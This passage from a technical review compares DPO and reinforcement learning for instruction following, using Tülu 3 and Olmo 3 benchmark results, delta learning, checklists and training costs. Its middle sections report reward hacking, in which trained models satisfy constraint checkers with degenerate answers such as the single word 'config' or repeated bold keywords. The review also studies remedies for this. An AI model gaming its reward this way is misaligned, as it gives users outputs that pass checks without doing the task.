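| 8B | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.5 | 28.9 |
| 8B | AlpacaEval | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 405B | IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| 405B | AlpacaEval | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

For the smaller model, DPO accounted for 8.3 of the 9.6 points gained on IFEval. RLVR added only 1.3, even though its training prompts included IFEval-style constraints. On IFBench, DPO added 4.8 points and RLVR added 3.4, but 3.4 points is only about ten of the benchmark's 300 prompts.

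Olmo 3 shows a different pattern.

| Model | Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | – |
| Think 7B | IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | – |
| Think 7B | AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | – |
| Think 32B | IFEval | 83.7 | 82.3 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Think 32B | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Think 32B | AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
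| Instruct 7B | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 | – |
| Instruct 7B | IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | – |
| Instruct 7B | AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | – |
| Instruct 32B | IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | – |
| Instruct 32B | IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | – |
| Instruct 32B | AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | – |

The IFEval and IFBench rows come from *Olmo 3*'s summary of precise instruction following. The paper's main results differ slightly, with the 32-billion-parameter Think model scoring 83.9% on IFEval after SFT and 80.6% after DPO.

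DPO lowered both Think models' scores on IFEval and IFBench by 1.4 to 2.6 points. IFEval results have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between repeated evaluations, so each drop is weak evidence on its own, though all four scores fell. The gains from reinforcement learning are far too large to be noise. The smaller Think model gained 12.3 points on IFEval and 13.3 on IFBench.

The longer run had its largest effect on instruction following. Between steps 750 and 2,300, the 32-billion-parameter Think model gained 20.5 points on IFBench, compared with 5.6 on AIME 2025. Over all of reinforcement learning, its AlpacaEval score fell from 78.6 to 69.1, the same score it had after SFT.

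The Instruct models gained much less on constraints. They trained for fewer steps and can't draft an answer and count its words before replying, as a model with a reasoning trace can. An experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues also suggests that reasoning helps. They trained three base models to reason before answering, with rewards only for meeting constraints. Two of these reached about 54% on IFBench, and the third, from the OLMo 2 family, reached 46.6%. Three models that had already been through instruction training reached only 45% to 46% without the reasoning format. The base models could also write longer answers and trained without a KL penalty, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

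### Why better answers did not teach constraints

Differences in the preference data probably explain why DPO improved Tülu 3's IFEval score but not Olmo 3's. In the Olmo 3 team's comparison, an early Instruct model scored 83.2% on IFEval before training on preference pairs, 84.5% after training on OLMo 2's pairs, and 78.6% after training on delta-learning pairs alone. The delta-learning pairs did greatly improve its MATH score, and adding judged pairs to them raised the IFEval score to 83.0%.

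Delta learning assumes that the stronger model's answer is better, which is less often true for constraints than for maths. With reasoning switched on, the model that wrote the chosen answers scores 87.4% on IFEval, and the one that wrote the rejected answers scores 62.3%. If their failures were independent, the chosen answer alone would follow the constraints in 33% of pairs, and the rejected answer alone in 8%. The other 59% would teach nothing about constraints. On AIME 2025, where the models score 71.0% and 15.2%, the same calculation gives 60% useful pairs and 4% misleading ones. Only about 11% of the prompts in the Think preference data come from sets written for precise instructions, which further weakens the training signal for constraints.

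This explains why instruction following would fail to improve, but not why it would get worse. The model may also have learned habits from the pairs, such as writing at greater length, that break word limits.

### Combining and checking constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on constraints alone. They took an instruction from Tülu 3's SFT data and added between one and six constraints. These came from IFEval's 25 types and from 29 new types that the team wrote for training. A list of conflicts prevented contradictory combinations. A program checked each constraint separately, and the reward was a weighted sum over the *n* constraints in the prompt:

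$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,m_i\,w_i$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the verifier's result for constraint *i*, and *m<sub>i</sub>* and *w<sub>i</sub>* are a multiplier and a weight that the developer sets. If every multiplier and weight is 1, an answer that meets four of five constraints gets a reward of 4, while Olmo 3's later rule gives it 0.

Partial credit matters most on hard prompts. If a model meets each of five constraints 60% of the time, independently, it meets all five only 8% of the time, and a group of eight answers has a 52% chance of containing no complete success. Under an all-or-nothing rule, all the answers in such a group would get the same reward, so the group would produce no update. If the reward were instead the sum of the scores for each constraint, the answers would nearly always differ in reward.

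The team used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt, and a run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight processors. Training the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B this way raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Scores improved most on constraints on individual words, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, where they rose from 7.0% to 48.1%.

Training on prompts with several constraints worked better than training on prompts with one. Using up to five or six constraints per prompt gave the best results, although IFEval prompts contain at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

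### How much of an IFEval score is familiarity?

Even after this training, the model scored 48 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that models have overfitted to IFEval's constraints. But IFBench is also harder by design. For example, writing ten palindromes of at least five letters would be difficult even for a model that had practised it, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

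A better test keeps the constraints the same and changes only the numbers in them. For example, the team trained one model on upper limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on upper limits of 1 to 20. Throughout training, it scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked about as well as training on the test range alone, and often better. What models learn therefore depends partly on the particular values they train on, and wider variation helps.

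The number of IFEval constraint types in training also had a clear effect on IFEval scores and a smaller one on IFBench scores. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) therefore treats IFEval as a test of familiar constraints and IFBench as a test of new ones. The same distinction applies to Olmo 3, because its reinforcement learning prompts used constraints from IFEval and from the 29 training types.

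However, some of the improvement on IFBench may come from practice on similar tasks. One of the 29 training constraints requires a keyword to appear at a given word position in a given sentence, and IFBench has a constraint with almost identical wording. Other constraints are closely related, such as copying a span of text by character position in training and by word position in the test.

### DPO against GRPO with the same verifiers

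Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO and GRPO directly, using the same prompts, constraints and verification functions. The DPO data had 31,751 prompts, with pairs of answers from five other models. In each pair, only the chosen answer met every constraint. They ran both methods from two starting points, Tülu 3 8B after SFT and the same model after its DPO stage. The scores use the strict rule, so they are not comparable with those in the Tülu 3 table above.

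| Starting point | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| After SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| After DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| After DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO leads DPO by 8.9 and 10.0 points on IFEval, or roughly 50 of its 541 prompts. The comparison does not include strict scores for the starting models, but *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports a strict score of 68.4% for the SFT model. From that baseline, DPO gained about 8 points and GRPO about 17.

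All the DPO pairs came from other models, while GRPO learned from the policy's own current answers. The comparison therefore changes the source and freshness of the answers along with the loss, so it doesn't show that GRPO has the better loss. Lanchantin and colleagues found that fresh answers closed most of a similar gap on everyday requests. Answers from two different models also differ in style and length, and DPO doesn't separate the differences that matter for the constraint from those that don't.

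The pairs also included few hard examples. The five models met every constraint in only 6% to 26% of cases. Of those successes, 54% came from prompts with a single constraint and 2% from prompts with five. DPO needs at least one complete success to make a pair, whereas GRPO can learn from partial successes.

On IFBench, GRPO leads DPO by only 3.4 points from the first starting point and 1.3 from the second, or about ten and four test prompts respectively. Neither method came near the 44.6% that the main GRPO run scored. That run may have used a different scoring rule, but most of the team's experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 training prompts, so the amount and variety of training data may matter more for new constraints than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

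### How a constraint displaces the task

The same main run cut Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3, while GSM8K fell by only about one point. The tiramisu request, in which no word may appear twice, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model writes eight answers, and seven are usable recipes that each repeat a word such as "the" or "cream". The eighth reads "Whisk mascarpone, soak ladyfingers, layer, chill, serve." and is the only one to pass. If advantages are divided by the standard deviation, it gets +2.65 and each recipe gets −0.38, so the update makes the bare list more likely and the recipes less likely. Shorter answers have fewer chances to repeat a word, and even the single word "Tiramisu" would earn full reward, so later updates keep pushing the model towards shorter answers.

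Trained models do behave like this. One model, trained by Pyatkin and colleagues, was asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer needed at least 972 words, several required keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never started the calculation.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the problem in five settings: two small Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B after DPO. In each setting, they used GRPO to train the model to meet constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10 how well the answers responded to the request with its constraint removed. On average, the share of IFBench prompts with all constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9% after training, while the quality rating fell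 from 4.51 to 2.96.

The quality rating fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training. One such prompt asks the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The original model gave a clear explanation that obeyed the rule, but the trained model answered only "config".

Some loss of quality is unavoidable with this measure. A few IFBench constraints require the model to repeat the request without answering it, so a reply that fully complies would get a very low rating. But the model's one-word explanation of a function was avoidable, because no constraint required it.

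Among leading models too, Yoon and colleagues found that those with higher IFBench scores tended to have lower quality ratings, this time averaged over three judges. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to a plain request was rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The verifier gave this reply full marks, but its quality rating was 2.00.

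### Adding a judge to the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues propose their mixed reward, from a verifier and a learned reward model, as a remedy. If *V* is the verifier's reward and *S* the reward model's score for the same answer, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. A bare list of cooking steps that passes a single constraint with *V* = 1 would now get 0.5, and a helpful recipe that also passes it would get 2.

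| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| + constraint reward alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| + mixed reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward prevented most of the fall on AlpacaEval, but it also cut the gain on IFEval by more than half and the gain on IFBench by about three-quarters. The mixed run lasted only 1,100 steps and might have improved with more.

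The Olmo 3 team mixed tasks instead of rewards. When it trained the smaller Think model on IFEval-style constraints alone, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Training on maths, code, constraints and chat scored by a judge together reached a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high. The mixed run earned lower rewards on the training prompts, which the team takes as a sign of less over-optimisation.

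Mixing tasks seems to limit the damage but not prevent it. AlpacaEval scores still fell during reinforcement learning in three of the four Olmo 3 models above. Yoon and colleagues also tested three Olmo 3 models on IFBench before and after reinforcement learning. In all three models, more answers met the constraints afterwards, but the answers' quality ratings fell. This is probably because programs alone set the reward on prompts with constraints, so the bare list would still score highest.

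Yoon and colleagues propose a cheaper check that needs no judge. Their method, CALIF, measures how natural an answer would be as a reply to the request alone. It uses ℓ, the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives the answer when the prompt omits the constraint. Before training, the reference model writes one answer to the full prompt and one to the plain request, and their values of ℓ set a lower limit ℓ<sub>0</sub> and an upper limit ℓ<sub>1</sub>. In the usual case, where ℓ<sub>0</sub> is no higher than ℓ<sub>1</sub>, an answer with a positive verifier reward *v* gets

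$$r=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ v+0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

"Config" is a very improbable explanation of a function, so it earns no bonus. The upper limit prevents a different problem, long and repetitive text, which a small Qwen3 model learned to write when the researchers simply rewarded high probability. Its average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

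| Average of five settings | Constraints met | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward alone | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Like the mixed reward, CALIF protects quality but loses more than half the gain on constraints. A stronger KL penalty did much worse. When it was large enough to hold the same small Qwen3 model's quality at its original level, the share of constraints met barely rose, from 22.2% to 23.0%. With rewards from a larger judge model, Tülu 3 8B had slightly better quality than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but met fewer constraints (26.9% against 29.8%).

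### Instructions that code cannot check

Users also ask for a friendly tone, or for an explanation that suits a beginner. Peng and colleagues call these soft constraints and built a reward, VerIF, that combines two checks. Code verifies length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, decides whether the answer meets all the soft constraints. The reward is the average of the two results, each 0 or 1. The training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and 78% of the constraints are soft.

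The work is divided according to what each checker does well. In a preliminary test, each checker picked which of two responses followed an instruction better. This test is also called IFBench but is unrelated to the benchmark in this section. When the worse response broke only a hard constraint, programs picked correctly 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it broke only a soft constraint, programs picked correctly 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%.

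GRPO with this reward raised the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval under the strict rule. The finished Tülu 3 scored 79.7% in the same tests. The SFT version's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0 instead of falling, but stayed well below the finished model's 39.9. This gap is consistent with DPO's large contribution to AlpacaEval scores in every model above. A second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gained almost 16 points on IFEval and lost one on AlpacaEval.

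Leaving out the judge reduced Tülu 3's IFEval score to 74.7%, but this also removed most of the constraints from the reward, so the result is weak evidence about the value of programs. Having the judge check every constraint gave 81.7%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger judge without a reasoning trace, gave only 76.9% in the combined reward. QwQ-32B, the better judge, occupied eight processors, and waiting for rewards took about 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter replacement that ran on one processor and reached 80.0%.

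Another approach breaks a request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies it to DPO. For each of 130,000 real user requests, a language model wrote a checklist by looking at answers of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then wrote two answers to each request. A larger model scored both answers on every item, 25 times each to reduce noise, and programs also scored the items that could be checked exactly. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item.

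The table compares this with other ways of ranking the same model's answers. InFoBench is a benchmark that also divides instructions into separate requirements, with a language model as judge.

| Preference signal for DPO | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
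| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 |

The checklist made the same judge far more useful, and without it all three scores fell. The checklist's advantage over the reward models is smaller on InFoBench, and the Skywork reward model did much better on AlpacaEval. Part of the InFoBench gain may arise because the checklists resemble the test. On IFEval, the improvement almost disappears under the strict rule, and every other signal lowered the strict score. Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs similarly improved general quality but not how well the model followed exact rules.

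Checklists can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports large IFEval gains for Cohere's Command R7B. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, and a language model was the only verifier. Training used neither IFEval's programs nor a list of the true constraints. MATH500 scores also rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points, although the training data contained no maths.

A model can exploit a checklist just as it can exploit a program. In early experiments for the 2025 checklist paper, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly and match its tone. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites later work by other researchers on the same problem, called reward hacking,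 in training with rubrics, which are sets of written grading criteria.

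## Is a preference stage worth running before reinforcement learning?

In the most direct test so far, a DPO stage before reinforcement learning was worth running. The Olmo 3 team gave a 7-billion-parameter model the same reinforcement learning with and without DPO first, and its average score was 74.1% with DPO and 71.9% without. DPO also takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. But the team ran each version only once, and the chosen answers for DPO came from a much stronger model. When an outside team tried the same order of stages on maths, DPO made no difference at two model sizes and lowered scores at two smaller ones.

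### Four versions of one model

The Olmo 3 team started from the Think model after SFT and trained one version with DPO, one with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning (RL in the tables), and one with both. The average score covers ten benchmarks.

| Training | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
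| SFT + RL | 71.9 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT + DPO + RL | 74.1 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

On its own, DPO raised the average more than reinforcement learning did. The two stages helped with different tasks. Across the two AIME exams, the model averaged 68.7% after DPO and stayed there after reinforcement learning, so the whole gain came from DPO. On IFEval, DPO lowered the score by 2.0 points and reinforcement learning then raised it by 6.4.

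The team writes that reinforcement learning brings greater improvements after DPO than directly after SFT, but the gain was slightly smaller after DPO, at 1.4 points compared with 1.8. The final scores were higher after DPO because reinforcement learning started from a better model.

### Does the version without DPO ever win?

After reinforcement learning, the version without DPO scored higher on two of the ten benchmarks, both by tiny margins, so the team's claim that it never did better is not strictly true.

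The team also measured how much scores vary when it tests the same model again, by evaluating 14 models three times each and averaging the standard deviations. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the difference between two single evaluations, which is about 1.4 times that of one evaluation. The team lists no figure for AIME 2025.

| Benchmark | Subject | Lead with DPO, after RL | Standard deviation of a difference |
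|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | +7.5 | 2.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Assorted reasoning | +3.6 | 0.5 |
| AIME 2024 | Maths | +3.2 | 0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | +2.7 | 0.4 |
| HumanEvalPlus | Programming | +2.0 | 0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Maths | +1.8 | – |
| AGIEval | Human exams | +1.6 | 0.6 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −0.2 | 0.8 |
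| IFEval | Precise instructions | −0.5 | 1.2 |

The scores on ZebraLogic and IFEval are effectively tied, and those on MMLU are nearly tied. Most of the other leads, and the 2.2-point lead in the average score, are too large for evaluation noise to explain.

These estimates leave out the noise from training itself, since two runs with the same settings can produce different models. The GPQA result suggests that this noise matters. The version with both stages scored 50.2%, but the released Think model, which also went through DPO and then had 1,400 steps of reinforcement learning, averaged 46.2% over three evaluations. Using that average instead would shrink the GPQA lead from 7.5 points to 3.5. The average lead on the other nine benchmarks is 1.6 points.

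The choice of training prompts probably doesn't explain the lead. For each run, the team removed the prompts that were already easy for the starting model, so the two runs used different sets. The version without DPO performed about as well when trained on the other version's prompts as it did when trained on its own.

The length of the run could matter more. On OMEGA, the maths benchmark that supplied many of the training problems, the versions with and without DPO ended with similar scores, and on AIME 2025 the version without DPO had almost caught up. The DPO version kept its lead on AlpacaEval throughout. A longer run might therefore erase more of the advantage on tasks that reinforcement learning rewards directly, but leave it in place elsewhere. The team stopped at 1,000 steps, while its larger Think model was still improving after 2,300.

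### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

The preference pairs in this test came from delta learning. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can improve by learning to prefer one answer to another even when neither is better than what it already writes. They attribute this improvement to the difference in quality between the two answers, which they call the delta.

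Their simplest experiment used the number of bold headings in an answer as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer headings, but not how many to write. The same effect is useful if the preferred answers are more accurate, but harmful if they are just longer.

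Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on Tülu 3 8B after SFT. They used one small model to write every chosen answer and an even smaller model from the same family to write every rejected one, without a judge. The averages cover 11 benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Average of the model writing chosen answers | Tülu's average after DPO | GSM8K score of the model writing chosen answers | Tülu's GSM8K score after DPO |
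|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | – | 63.0 | – | 84.2 |

The best set of weak pairs matched Tülu 3's original preference data, in which GPT-4o rated answers from much larger models. Preferring the larger model's answer in each pair was a good substitute for using a judge. GPT-4o agreed with that choice on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers gave an average score of 62.9.

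### Why two poor teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this result for logistic regression, a simple model that outputs yes or no. The student, with parameter vector θ₀, outputs yes for an input *x* if θ₀·*x* is positive. A perfect model has the vector θ\*, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and θ\*. Two teachers, with vectors θ<sub>c</sub> and θ<sub>r</sub>, supply the chosen and rejected answers.

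If *y<sub>c</sub>* and *y<sub>r</sub>* are the teachers' answers, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the update for one pair is proportional to (*y<sub>c</sub>* − *y<sub>r</sub>*)*x*. Pairs on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over normally distributed inputs, the update points in the direction

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Let α<sub>0</sub>, α<sub>c</sub> and α<sub>r</sub> be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with θ\*. The part of *v* that points towards θ\* is α<sub>c</sub> − α<sub>r</sub>, which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second. A small step in this direction improves the student if

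$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_v\rangle>0$$

where *e*<sub>0</sub> and *e<sub>v</sub>* are the parts of the student's normalised vector and of *v* at right angles to θ\*. The first term is the useful signal. The second measures how far the update strengthens mistakes that the student already makes.

If the student is right about 80% of the time and the teachers 67% and 60%, the cosines are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the useful signal is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. With many dimensions, the teachers' errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's, so the second term is close to zero and the student improves. But language models often learn from similar text, so their errors may overlap more than in this setting. The proof also limits the length of training, because a student trained for too long starts to learn the teachers' errors.

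### How much of the gain is distillation?

Olmo 3 had a strong teacher. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, averaged 83.2% on the ten benchmarks, compared with 70.3% for an early version of the student and 35.1% for Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Because the DPO stage could pass on skills from a stronger model, while most of the rewards in reinforcement learning came from programs, the four-way test compares two sources of information as well as two methods.

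More SFT on answers from the stronger Qwen3 32B lowered the student's AIME scores, while DPO raised them. The average across the ten benchmarks fell from 70.3% to 64.5% with more SFT and rose to 72.9% with DPO. On LiveCodeBench, the score fell from 67.0% to 55.1% with more SFT and rose to 72.6% with DPO. The Olmo 3 team attributes the drop to the original SFT data being better, but this is uncertain because Qwen3 32B was so far ahead of the student. A change in style or subject matter could also have lowered the scores.

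The experiments on Tülu 3 separate the effects of distillation and contrast more clearly, though not on every test. On MATH, all three models that wrote chosen answers scored above the student's 31.2%, so distillation could explain the student's gain there. On IFEval, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0%, below the student's 71.3%, yet training on pairs with its chosen answers raised the student to 78.6%. Two of the three models also started behind the student on GSM8K, and a student can't reach such scores by imitating these models' answers.

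A developer without access to a stronger model might train on preference pairs that favour its own model's answers over those of a smaller model from the same family. Geng and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the rejected answers. The average score rose by only 0.4 points, from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. Meta had already trained this model with several rounds of DPO, so there may have been little left to gain. The result still suggests that the benefit could be much smaller without a stronger model.

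### Choosing the pairs

To find out which preference pairs work best, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B on 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o rated samples of the Qwen models' answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the paired models' ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered less, and once they were about as good as Tülu's own, better ones added little.

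Two datasets made the student worse. In both, the largest model, at 72 billion parameters, wrote the chosen answers, and models with 32 or 14 billion wrote the rejected ones. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell, as in the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues describe. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

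Contrast also mattered in the Olmo 3 team's comparison of preference pairs for the Instruct model. The averages below cover nine benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Average after DPO |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 |
| Newer models and a better judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with some weaker models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning | 57.6 |
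| Delta learning and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Adding judged pairs to delta learning raised the average score by 2.8 points, but about two-thirds of that gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5% to 66.9%. Adding the pairs slightly lowered scores on LiveCodeBench and GPQA.

No single number of preference pairs suits every task, since chat and logic scores peak with fewer pairs than AIME scores do. Adding prompts on a subject also doesn't reliably improve scores in that subject. When the team increased the share of coding prompts, coding scores fell. The team therefore chose the number of pairs and the mix of subjects by experiment, which adds to the work the stage requires.

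The highest-scoring DPO model may also be the wrong starting point for reinforcement learning. The length filter for the Instruct model's chat pairs lowered maths scores at first, but it led to better results after reinforcement learning, and training went more smoothly. Runs that started from a higher-scoring but wordier DPO model tended to become unstable or get worse sooner. A developer who plans to run reinforcement learning should judge a DPO model partly by how well it trains afterwards.

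### What each stage costs

The two stages for the 7-billion-parameter Think model involved similar numbers of updates. DPO passed once through 150,000 stored pairs in batches of 128, which is about 1,170 updates, and reinforcement learning took 1,400. Almost all of the difference in compute comes from generating new answers during reinforcement learning.

Each step of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning needed at least 512 new answers, and answers from the Think models averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The team used seven machines to generate answers and two to update the model. The updating machines were idle most of the time, so generation used about 14 times as much computation as learning. The run took about 15 days on machines with eight processors each, which is roughly 26,000 processor-hours, or $52,000 at the team's price of $2 per processor-hour.

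The team later repeated the run in six days with better software. The old software generated answers in fixed batches and waited for the longest answer in each batch to finish. Answers averaged 14,628 tokens and were limited to about 32,000, so up to 54% of the computation could be wasted. The new software starts another answer as soon as one finishes. In a small benchmark, this and other changes raised the speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second.

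For the 32-billion-parameter model, one DPO run took at most 1,152 processor-hours, or about $2,300. The first five days of reinforcement learning, which covered 750 steps, took nearly 27,000 processor-hours, or $54,000. At that price, $2,300 would have bought about 32 more steps. If AIME 2025 scores had kept rising at the rate seen during the longer run, those steps would have added about 0.1 points, compared with the 4.5 points DPO added.

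These figures exclude the possibly large amount of computation needed to generate the pairs. Qwen3 32B has more than four times as many parameters as the smaller Think model, and computation per token grows roughly in proportion. If all the answers were equally long, generating 150,000 chosen answers with Qwen3 32B would take about as much computation as generating the 717,000 rollouts that the smaller model trained on. The chosen answers were probably shorter, since many of the prompts were everyday requests. A developer can also reuse the same answers for every learning rate and model size, while each reinforcement learning run needs new rollouts.

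Using a smaller teacher model reduces the computation and money needed to generate preference data. Geng and colleagues estimate that using a 3-billion-parameter model for the chosen answers cut the computation to about 6% of what Tülu 3's method needed. It also saved about $10,000 in fees for GPT-4o's ratings.

### Tests by other teams

The closest outside test found little benefit. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, trained models with SFT on about 9,500 maths solutions and then with GRPO on 10,659 problems. A second version added a DPO stage with 70,352 pairs between SFT and GRPO. A third left out DPO and used about 80,000 solutions for SFT. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

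| Model | SFT + RL | SFT + DPO + RL | Larger SFT + RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 67.2 | 67.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.4 | 58.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.2 | 50.5 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.6 | 18.3 | 29.9 |

DPO did not change the average score for the two larger models and lowered it by more than three points for the two smaller ones. On AIME alone, it raised the largest model's score by 3.1 points and lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's by 6.5.

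Li and colleagues used DPO as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it than the Olmo 3 team did. In another of their experiments, the 4-billion-parameter model with DPO was taken from step 60 and the one without DPO from step 166, so the two may also have had different amounts of reinforcement learning.

The starting models may also explain why the two teams disagree. Olmo 3 Think had already been trained on 2.27 million SFT examples, and further imitation made it worse. The models in the outside test were trained on about 9,500 examples, and for the 3-billion-parameter Llama a larger SFT stage helped far more than DPO. DPO may be most useful once a model has little left to learn from imitation. The 14-billion-parameter result doesn't fully fit this explanation, because neither more SFT nor DPO raised that model's average.

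*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found small gains from DPO after SFT but did not follow it with reinforcement learning. Its models translate a problem into logical statements and use the program Z3 to check whether the statements can all be true at once. SFT used solutions that reached the right answer with a sound check. DPO then contrasted these with failed solutions and with correct answers whose checks were weak. The table gives the share of 7,254 problems that each model solved in all four attempts.

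| Model size | Starting model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 64.1% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| 9B | 85.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| 27B | 97.7% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

DPO added between 1.1 and 2.5 points. Its preference pairs can also teach the model to choose the better-supported of two solutions that reach the same correct answer, whereas a reward based only on that answer gives both the same score.

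### Dividing the work between the stages

Another argument for using both stages is that they suit different kinds of instruction. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a preference stage for soft constraints, such as an encouraging tone, and then GRPO for hard ones, such as valid code in a given format. They argue that a single overall signal blurs the two kinds of constraint, because tone needs to be judged by comparing responses while format has a definite right answer.

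Their preference loss compares one chosen answer *y*<sup>+</sup> with several rejected ones at once. With r̂ for DPO's implicit reward, it is

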